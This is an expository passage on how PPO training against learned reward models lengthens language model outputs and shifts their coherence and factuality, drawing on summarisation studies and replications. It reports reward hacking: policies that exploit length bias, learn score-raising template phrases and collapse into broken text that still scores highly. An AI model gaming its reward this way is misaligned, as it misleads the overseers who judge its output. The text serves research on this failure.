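# How PPO training against a reward model changes the length, coherence and factuality of language model outputs

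## How PPO trains a language model against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer a single score. The language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness. Developers often train the language model against the reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) first tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games.

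The training also changes features of the text that nobody directly asked for. Answers usually get longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured an average of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before PPO and 230 after it on one question-answering dataset. Coherence and the share of an answer's claims that are true can each rise or fall. These changes depend largely on what the reward model learned from its training data and how strongly PPO then optimises against it.

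### Fine-tuning and the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the pipeline that later work has largely followed. OpenAI used it to build the InstructGPT models from GPT-3. A pretrained model like GPT-3 continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by contractors. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for PPO and the baseline for any change in length, coherence or factuality that PPO causes.

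The next step is to train the reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, mostly written by SFT models, and each ranking breaks down into pairs (six from four answers, 36 from nine). These labelled pairs are the preference data. To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace its final layer, which would normally choose the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for policies of 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at 175 billion could be unstable.

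To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $R$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big),$$

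where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer; a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other. The loss falls when the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other one's. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their labellers' own example answers averaged 0.

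The labels are noisy. In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time. Random disagreement of this kind is fairly harmless because it averages out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias does not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues theoretically that a systematic shift in raters' choices persists through the Bradley-Terry fit as a difference in scores, which then changes how often the trained policy produces one kind of answer over another.

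The reward model is trained on which answer labellers preferred, not on why they preferred it. If labellers pick the longer answer somewhat more often because it contains more, the reward model may learn to favour content, or it may learn to favour length, which is easier to detect and predicts the choices in the training pairs nearly as well. A reward model that scores longer answers higher than their quality warrants has a length bias. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) looked at the test pairs where their reward models' scores differed most from human choices. For a prompt about the Chinese gymnast Zou Kai, people preferred a short, correct answer, but the reward model gave a significantly higher score to a longer one that was largely invented. Their English reward model also gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information.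 These are the worst cases from a test set, so they don't show how common the error is.

### The PPO stage

In the last stage, the language model being trained, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. People don't label any data during this stage (InstructGPT used roughly 31,000 unlabeled prompts for PPO), so the reward model's errors go uncorrected unless someone collects new comparisons.

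The policy does not train on the raw score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtracted a penalty for departing from the SFT model:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the SFT model's probability for the same answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models, measured in nats. At a divergence of 2 nats, the policy's answers are typically about seven times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). PPO therefore trains the policy to maximise average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

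According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are most trustworthy. The size of $\beta$ means little by itself, because reward models differ in the scale of their scores, and doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$.

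The penalty splits into one term per token, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The reward model scores the answer only once, at the last token, which makes the optimisation awkward. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reconstruction of the summarisation work, the reward model was trained only on its output at the marker that ends a text, so an answer without the marker has no defined score. The implementation stops generation at 48 tokens and gives unfinished summaries a fixed reward of −1, which incidentally keeps summaries shorter.

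A single score at the end of 200 tokens leaves open which tokens earned it. PPO uses another network for this, the value model, which developers usually start from a copy of the reward model. It reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the total reward still to come. The advantage of a token is roughly how much better things turned out after that token than the value model had predicted before it. With $V_t$ for the prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward at that token (the KL charge, plus the reward model's score if it is the last), the one-step surprise is

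$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

The usual estimate of the advantage, $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, gives less weight to later prediction errors $\delta$. This version omits discounting, as in the summarisation work. When $\lambda$ is near 0, the estimate relies heavily on the value model, which may be wrong; when $\lambda$ is near 1, it relies on the rewards of the particular answer, which are noisy.

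The policy develops a length bias through many small updates, although no token is rewarded for length itself. For example, suppose the value model predicts a reward of 0.5 after 60 tokens, because most answers continue past that point and the longer ones score well. If the policy stops there and the reward model gives the short answer 0.4, the end marker has an advantage of about −0.1, and the next update makes stopping at that point slightly less likely.

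The adjustments themselves follow PPO's clipped objective. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy now, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If a token had a positive advantage, raising its probability helps the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. For a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way, say by making a good token rarer. The unclipped term then applies in full, and the optimiser has every incentive to undo the mistake.

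Clipping lets PPO reuse each batch for several updates without a destructively large change to the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from its last version, so the policy can still move far from the SFT model in many small steps. The KL penalty, unlike clipping, grows with the total distance from the SFT model. In language-model experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that several adjustments stabilised training for a time, but only a penalty on KL divergence or on the policy's entropy kept it stable for long. Their failed runs are a fair example of over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. Reward kept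 climbing while human and GPT-4 evaluations did not improve, and the collapsed policies wrote uniformly longer answers.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how PPO's complexity led researchers to simpler methods, including GRPO and variants of the older REINFORCE algorithm, which don't use a separate value model. Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov and colleagues) also removes the separate reward model and trains the policy on preference pairs. It has the same penalised objective as PPO, though, and most of what follows concerns that objective more than the algorithm.

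### How a correlation in the reward model becomes a shift in the outputs

For a given prompt, one can write down the policy that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times KL:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the SFT model with every answer's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and then rescaled by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof. Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

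$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}) = \beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not involve the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only maximum, and training tries to bring the policy closer to this target, which is determined by the SFT model, the reward model and $\beta$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the SFT model in this formula as a prior and the reward as evidence.

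Now suppose that reward rises by $a$ for each extra token, that the rest of the score has nothing to do with length, and that the SFT model's answer lengths follow roughly a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Reweighting multiplies the density of each length $\ell$ by $e^{a\ell/\beta}$:

$$e^{-(\ell-m)^2/2s^2}\cdot e^{a\ell/\beta}\ \propto\ e^{-\left(\ell-m-as^2/\beta\right)^2/2s^2}.$$

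The result is a normal distribution of the same width with its mean moved up by $as^2/\beta$. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is the square of the shift divided by $2s^2$.

For example, if $s = 40$ tokens, $a = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.04$ (the value Singhal and colleagues used), the mean length rises by $0.002 \times 1600 / 0.04 = 80$ tokens, and the KL divergence from the SFT model is $80^2/3200 = 2$ nats. The rise is two standard deviations, so the new average is a length that only about one SFT answer in 44 exceeded. At 0.002 per token, an answer 100 tokens longer scores 0.2 higher, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that a labeller would choose it 55% of the time. A check of the reward model on ordinary pairs could easily miss a bias that small. Tripling $\beta$ to 0.12 would cut the rise to about 27 tokens.

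A real run will not match these figures. Many set-ups cap the length of answers, so a policy near the cap cannot make them much longer. In most runs, PPO also stops well short of the optimum. The score depends on other features of the text too, which may compete with length for the same movement away from the SFT model or be correlated with length, and the reward per token may shrink as answers get longer. The form of the result is still useful. The shift in length grows with the slope of the reward and the spread of lengths in the SFT model, and it shrinks as the penalty grows.

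Length is only one case. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version while studying why trained models agree with users' false beliefs. For any bounded feature $g$ of an answer, the change in its average between the SFT model and the optimal policy is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\ e^{R/\beta}\big),$$

with the covariance taken over the SFT model's own answers. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.) Under a strong penalty this comes to roughly $\mathrm{Cov}(g,R)/\beta$, and with length as the feature that gives $as^2/\beta$ again. The formula contains no term for whether a feature deserves its reward. A feature that never varies in the SFT model's answers cannot shift at all, and one that rarely varies shifts little unless the reward attached to it is large. Under a weak penalty the exponential also gives great weight to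 the few highest-scoring answers, so Shapira and colleagues warn that a handful of extreme scores can reverse the direction that average scores would suggest.

PPO can make a model more or less truthful, depending on whether the reward model scores answers with invented details slightly higher or lower. Suppose 20% of the SFT model's answers contain an invented detail, and the reward model scores those answers 0.05 higher because they sound more complete. With $\beta = 0.04$, their weight goes up by a factor of $e^{1.25}$, about 3.5, and their share rises from 20% to 47%. If the reward model instead scored those answers 0.05 lower, their share would fall to about 7%.

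Coherence has more protection, because a fluent SFT model gives garbled text very low probability and the penalty therefore penalizes such text heavily. This protection is limited, since at $\beta = 0.04$ a lead of 0.28 in the reward score outweighs a thousandfold difference in probability ($e^{0.28/0.04} = e^{7} \approx 1{,}100$). If a reward model's training pairs came mostly from SFT models, it has seen few broken texts, and an error of that size on one of them would not be surprising.

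The formula describes an ideal that can be computed without running PPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes doing this with pools of 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, weighting each answer in proportion to $e^{R/\beta}$. Best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, also involves no training. Shapira and colleagues show that it amplifies features common among high-scoring answers in much the same way, so a shift in length does not prove that PPO in particular caused it.

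### How experiments measure the three features

Length is easier to measure than coherence or factuality. Experimenters count the tokens in each output and report the mean over a set of test prompts. Different families of models divide text into tokens differently, so their counts are not exactly comparable. A cap on output length can also hide growth.

Coherence has no agreed definition. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate how easy a summary was to read on its own, on a scale from 1 to 7, and to rate accuracy and coverage separately, so a fluent summary full of errors can score well on coherence. Other experimenters have annotators mark error spans, the stretches of text that are repetitive, irrelevant or broken, and then count them. Spans show where an answer fails, but a longer answer has more room for errors, so it can have more errors in total than a shorter one but fewer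 per sentence. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model, is a poor substitute for either method, because it fell in Zheng and colleagues' failed runs as the policy collapsed into fixed patterns.

Factuality has two quite different kinds of test. One is factual precision, the share of an answer's separate claims that a source supports. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a widely used version of it. An annotator or a model splits the answer $y$ into a set $\mathcal{A}_y$ of atomic facts, short statements that each hold one piece of information, and checks each against a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$:

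$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{I}\big[\mathcal{C}\text{ supports }a\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise, and the model's score is the average over the prompts that it answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. A wrong birthplace therefore lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. The score also ignores what an answer omits. A model can raise it by declining to answer or by writing less, and an answer with 21 supported claims out of 30 scores lower (0.70) than one with 8 out of 10 (0.80), even though it contains far more true information. When PPO changes length, a change in precision should be interpreted alongside the number of claims.

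The other kind tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health and law, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those results are now out of date, but researchers kept using the questions to test trained models. A refusal to comment counts as truthful, so researchers often also report the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. This distinction matters for RLHF because when Ouyang and colleagues instructed their PPO models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, the models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers.

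A model can improve on one of these tests and get worse on the other, because avoiding a known myth and getting thirty details of a person's life right require different knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models invented information in tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text. InstructGPT did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT had undergone both fine-tuning and PPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of PPO.

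Most experiments also report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a model's answer to its opponent's. A model that matches its opponent wins 50%. Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries as the opponent, while Ouyang and colleagues used their 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The judges may be people or another language model, which is much cheaper.

Automated judges are a weak check on PPO because they may share the reward model's length bias. If both favour longer answers, PPO can raise the reward by lengthening the answers, and the win rate can rise too, even if quality has barely improved. Singhal and colleagues, who relied partly on simulated judges, cautioned that those judges might be biased towards length. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes this bias as a major problem for AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test on which longer outputs alone can raise a model's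 win rate. Human judges can also favour longer answers, but experimenters can give them instructions and ask them about accuracy separately.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects automated win rates for answer length. For each model, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, then estimates the win rate as if the lengths were equal. This raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98, which is good evidence that the raw win rates partly measured length. The correction does not remove any other bias that the judge shares with the reward model, such as a preference for a confident tone.

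## Summaries of Reddit posts: preference, length and coherence

Summaries of short posts are well suited to studying these changes because a cap keeps their length within a narrow range and a labeller can check every statement against the post. The models in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 summarisation experiment are small by current standards, but the experiment is still useful because people judged the outputs for preference, coverage, accuracy and coherence, and because it includes runs with too weak a KL penalty.

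### Data, models and the main result

The posts came from a public collection of about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) summary by its writer. Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these posts are about relationships. They limited the summary length because PPO policies tended to write close to the maximum, and a comparison at equal length requires human summaries that are about as long. PPO requires only prompts, so for that stage they could use a larger set of about 288,000 posts without filtering the summaries.

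Contract labellers supplied 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Before seeing the post or choosing between two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each one seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The PPO policies had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, and the supervised models went up to 13 billion. In each main run, the policy, reward model and value model were the same size, so the results by size can't separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a larger reward model. PPO ran for a million summaries with $\beta = 0.05$. The 1.3B policy ended 18 nats from its SFT model, and the 6.7B policy ended 14 nats from its own. Spread over 48 tokens, 18 nats makes each token about one and a half times as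 probable as under the SFT model, a fairly gentle change.

Labellers compared each model's summary with the one the Reddit poster wrote. They preferred the 1.3B policy's summary 61% of the time and the 6.7B policy's about 70% of the time. For a supervised model ten times the size of the 1.3B policy, the figure was 43%.

The supervised models were trained to imitate the same summaries they were compared with, so a score somewhat below 50% is not surprising. A fairer baseline would have been trained on careful example summaries that took the same number of labelling hours, but Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford one. The gap between 61% and 43% is good evidence that training on comparisons works better than imitating Reddit users, but weaker evidence about how PPO compares with supervised fine-tuning on good examples.

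### How much of the preference is length

The PPO policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and labellers liked longer summaries within the 48-token limit. To separate length from the rest, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, much like the later length correction for AlpacaEval. The probability that a labeller prefers summary $A$ to summary $B$ is

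$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + c\,\log(\ell_A/\ell_B)\big),$$

where $q$ is a fitted quality for each model, $\ell$ is the length of the summary and $c$ is the strength of the labellers' taste for length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero.

Correcting for length lowered the PPO policies' win rates against the human summaries by about 5 points, which left the 6.7B policy at about 65%. A fall from 70% to 65% is 0.23 in log-odds, so the difference in length alone would give the policy a win rate of about 56% against otherwise equal summaries. Length explained about a third of the 6.7B policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

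The correction for length may remove too much, because a summary that includes more of the post is usually longer, and labellers were supposed to reward the added content. The regression also assumes that extra length helps every model's summaries equally, which the results on news articles contradict.

For that test, the models trained on Reddit posts summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles with no further training, and labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7B PPO policy averaged 175 characters and a rating of 5.25, compared with 127 characters and 4.41 for the supervised model. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 points higher among the supervised model's summaries and 0.87 points higher among the policy's. At those rates, the 48-character difference accounts for 0.18 to 0.42 points of the 0.84-point gain, or between about a fifth and a half. The policy's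 higher rate also suggests that it used the extra length more for content than for padding.

### Coverage, accuracy and coherence

Labellers also rated the Reddit summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary got 7 for coherence if it was perfectly clear on its own, 4 if mistakes or confusing phrasing made it a bit hard to understand, and 1 if it was impossible to understand. A summary could get at most 5 for accuracy if it contained any statement, however small, that the post did not support. Coverage measured how much of the important information the summary included.

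Stiennon and colleagues' PPO policies scored higher than the supervised models on all four rating scales, with the largest gain in coverage. The 6.7B policy got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the human-written summaries.

Coverage probably gained most partly because coherence had almost no room to improve, since every model scored high on it. For a post about forgetting to send a boss a schedule, the title copied word for word got 7 for coherence, 7 for accuracy and 3 for coverage. The guidance for comparisons also favoured content. It told labellers to give most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then to clarity and accuracy, and it ranked concision fifth out of six. A reward model trained on such choices will mostly score content, and a policy that writes up to the length limit has more space for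 it.

Ratings of the 6.7B models on three sample posts follow the same pattern. The supervised model scored 7 for coherence on all three posts, but 3, 2 and 7 for coverage. The PPO policy scored 6, 7 and 7 on both measures. Three posts are weak evidence, but they illustrate how overall quality can improve a lot with little change in coherence.

Accuracy rose too, even though the 6.7B policy copied slightly less from the post than the supervised model did. About 46% of its word pairs matched the post in order, compared with 49% for the supervised model. At 1.3B, copying increased from 49% to 53%. Labellers sometimes accepted an error in exchange for coverage. One post was by a bride who dreaded shopping for a dress without her mother. Four of seven labellers preferred a summary that wrongly described her as having doubts about trying on dresses, while three preferred an accurate summary that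 missed most of the story. Stiennon and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the trade-off, so it isn't typical. A reward model trained on choices like these would still learn to penalise a small invention less than an omission.

### What the reward model learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8%. If these are percentage points, the three doublings of data add about 3 points and the roughly six doublings of size add about 11. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single human labeller.

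Average accuracy doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the reward model still makes. The researchers therefore built pairs of summaries in which one was better by design, and counted how often the reward model scored it higher. For some pairs, labellers edited a summary to improve it, and other labellers judged the result.

| Better summary against worse one | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | People |
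| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, against the same text with the people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% | – |
| First three sentences of the post, against the same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% | – |
| Post title, against the title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Human summary, against the same with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% | – |
| Improving edit that shortens the summary | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
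| Improving edit that lengthens it | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |

The edits show a length bias in both reward models. The models favoured the improved summary about as often as people did when the edit made it longer, but less often than people did when the edit made it shorter. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters narrowed the gap on shortening edits only from about 13 percentage points to 10. (The main text of the paper gives a slightly larger gap for the 6.7B model, 62.6% against 76.4% for people.)

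The bias was smaller on ordinary pairs. When both summaries came from the 6.7B supervised model, labellers chose the longer one 57% of the time and the 6.7B reward model scored it higher 60% of the time. On pairs from the 1.3B supervised model, the two rates did not differ. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports that the summaries labellers chose in the preference data were only slightly longer than those they rejected, with medians of 32 and 30 tokens. On news articles, however, always picking the longer summary matched the labellers' choice 62.4% of the time, almost as often as the 6.7B reward model did (66.5%).

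The results on coherence are mixed. The larger reward model was better at detecting shuffled sentences and swapped roles, but worse at penalising a repeated title. Labellers would easily spot a repeated title, but the training comparisons presumably contained few examples of it.

### When the KL penalty is loosened

To test how far PPO could optimise a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several 1.3B policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model, varying only the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$, and asked labellers to compare the results with the human summaries. The final policy's KL divergence from the SFT model was 3.8 nats with $\beta$ at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05. Halving $\beta$ thus increased the divergence fivefold. This is close to the fourfold increase expected from the simple model of length in the previous section, where KL divergence grows with the inverse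 square of $\beta$.

Under light optimisation, people liked the summaries more as the reward rose. Past a certain point they liked them less, although the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. Researchers later fitted curves to this effect, called over-optimisation, in experiments with a simulated judge.

The published examples come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the SFT model. Over 48 tokens that is about 5 nats per token, so a typical token was well over a hundred times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model. For a post about a broken fridge, the policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest contained a complaint about negative effects, swearing and a plea for help. The other samples follow nearly the same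 template, with the same misspellings, such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise", and nearly all end with a plea for help.

All eight samples stay on the general topic of their posts, which is odd for text this broken. Stiennon and colleagues describe them as long and low in quality but still a rough match for the posts. The details are less accurate, and six samples mention an attempted compromise that appears in none of the matching human summaries. The policy had apparently learned phrases that raised the score whatever the post was about.

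The pleas may come from the reward model favoring summaries that ask for advice. Most posts in the dataset ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. Adding "What should I do?" to a summary raised its score from the final 1.3B reward model about two thirds of the time, even for posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice. If the earlier reward model had the same flaw, an unrestrained policy would have learned to add such pleas. This is a guess, because the researchers ran that check only on the final models.

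Best-of-n sampling against ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, also stopped improving summaries as optimisation increased. It did so sooner and at a lower quality than best-of-n sampling against the reward models. At the same average reward, labellers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally, although PPO had moved farther from the SFT model, so distance in nats is not a reliable guide to quality across methods.

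Before training the final reward models, Stiennon and colleagues collected new comparisons of summaries from their current policies. More than 8,000 of these pairs came from policies trained against the earlier 1.3B reward model. The researchers did not train a final reward model without these pairs, so how much the pairs contributed is unknown.

### The same experiment with Pythia models

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) repeats the experiment on the same posts and comparisons, with open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each size had four runs that differed only in random seed, and $\beta$ was again 0.05. GPT-3.5, rather than people, judged the summaries, so the win rates are hard to compare with those of 2020.

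The effect of model size was much the same. Reward-model accuracy rose from 62.8% at 1B to 66.9% at 2.8B and 68.9% at 6.9B, an average of about 2.2 points per doubling, with most of the gain between 1B and 2.8B. The held-out comparisons included many pairings of models that were absent from the training comparisons, so they partly tested how well the reward models generalized to unfamiliar text. On one batch, the 1B reward model was near chance at 50.8%, while the 6.9B model reached 65.3%. Policies also improved with size, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time.

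The PPO models also wrote longer summaries than the SFT models. When the replication compared summaries of similar length, PPO still won at every length, which supports the 2020 finding that length explains only part of the preference. But the win rate also rose with length. That could mean that longer summaries were better or that GPT-3.5 was biased towards them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

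Summary length also depends on factors other than the reward model. Reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread, led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate. At equal lengths, the policies with and without whitening performed about the same, so the lower win rate was mostly due to length. Supervised fine-tuning can also affect length. Many developers use the end-of-text token as padding too, and because training ignores padding, the model never learns when to stop. A policy that starts from such a model may write too much even before PPO training begins.

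Coherence also collapsed in the replication, although nobody had loosened the KL penalty. Two of the 1B runs ended about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had stopped putting spaces between words, so that one summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet both runs scored higher than the others on the total reward that PPO was optimising, which includes the penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$, a divergence of 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points from the reward. The scores of the 1B reward models had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on held-out summaries, so the run-together text must have raised the reward model's score a great deal to offset the penalty.

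Stiennon and colleagues used the same $\beta$ on a policy of similar size, which ended at 18 nats and wrote readable summaries, so the size of $\beta$ alone doesn't explain the collapse. The failures in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* occurred at the model size with the weakest reward model, which agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B. The weak reward model is a plausible cause, but those runs also used the smallest policies.

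For the runs that did not collapse, the replication provides less evidence about coherence than the 2020 ratings do, because GPT-3.5 gave one verdict that combined accuracy, coverage and coherence. The printed samples suggest that a summary can be fluent but inaccurate. In one post, the writer's mother woke the writer with a loud television, and the writer took revenge by playing music that shook the walls. The 1B policy's summary reads smoothly but wrongly attributes the shaking to the mother. A 6.9B reward model scored it 1.33, compared with 1.34 for the correct human summary and −3.99 for the SFT model's summary.

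### Longer and more repetitive answers in a 2025 study

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, studied open-ended answers rather than summaries. They compared LLaMA-7B before any fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning and after PPO, on technical questions from Stack Exchange and on general instructions. They trained their own models for the technical questions and took the instruction models from AlpacaFarm, a public project for RLHF research.

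On the instructions, the supervised fine-tuned model's outputs were about three times as long as the base model's, and PPO lengthened them further. A GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to a GPT-4 model's on 9% of instructions after supervised fine-tuning and on 21% after PPO. These are raw AlpacaEval win rates, not adjusted for length, so some of the rise may be due to longer answers.

Xu and Zubiaga measured repetition by the proportion of word sequences in the outputs that were distinct. This fell from 0.42 for the base model to 0.24 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.18 after PPO, so most of the fall came before PPO. The measure also drops as text gets longer, because common phrases recur, and they did not correct for this. A separate score for how similar the outputs were in meaning rose from 0.06 to 0.09 with supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 0.07 with PPO. Xu and Zubiaga conclude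 that RLHF reduces diversity of meaning as well as wording, but the drop in similarity after PPO suggests that this stage slightly increased diversity of meaning.

Xu and Zubiaga's claim that RLHF makes text easier to detect as machine-written holds for only one of their two tasks. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one. On the instructions, PPO raised this chance from 0.80 to 0.91 for the detector Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.70 to 0.81 for GPTZero. On the technical questions, it fell from 0.89 to 0.84 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.82 to 0.72 for GPTZero. Both detectors generally did better on longer texts, so the rise on the instructions may partly be another effect of length.

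PPO also lowered the single-word ROUGE score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 0.193 to 0.179 on the technical questions. This drop may not mean that quality fell. In the summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from a PPO policy.

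The 2025 study didn't include coherence ratings, so it can't confirm or refute the high scores from 2020. Its examples show a fault that would hardly lower a score on the 2020 scale. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the SFT model answered in 35 words. The PPO model gave nearly the same answer but added advice on watering and sunlight, for a total of 85 words. One of the added sentences contradicts itself by recommending both letting the soil dry out completely before watering and watering once the top few inches feel dry. Every sentence is clear, so the answer might well have scored 7 for coherence on the 2020 scale. A 48-token summary has little room for such faults, and later experiments on longer answers counted error spans instead of using that scale.

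## Question answering and dialogue: how much of the reward gain is length

The Reddit summaries had little room to grow because they were capped at 48 tokens, a limit that answers to open questions don't have. Singhal and colleagues used such answers to measure how much of PPO's reward gain comes from length alone, in a paper released in October 2023 and revised in July 2024. Papers from 2026 still cite the result, sometimes in support of claims that go beyond it.

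### Three datasets and a 7B model

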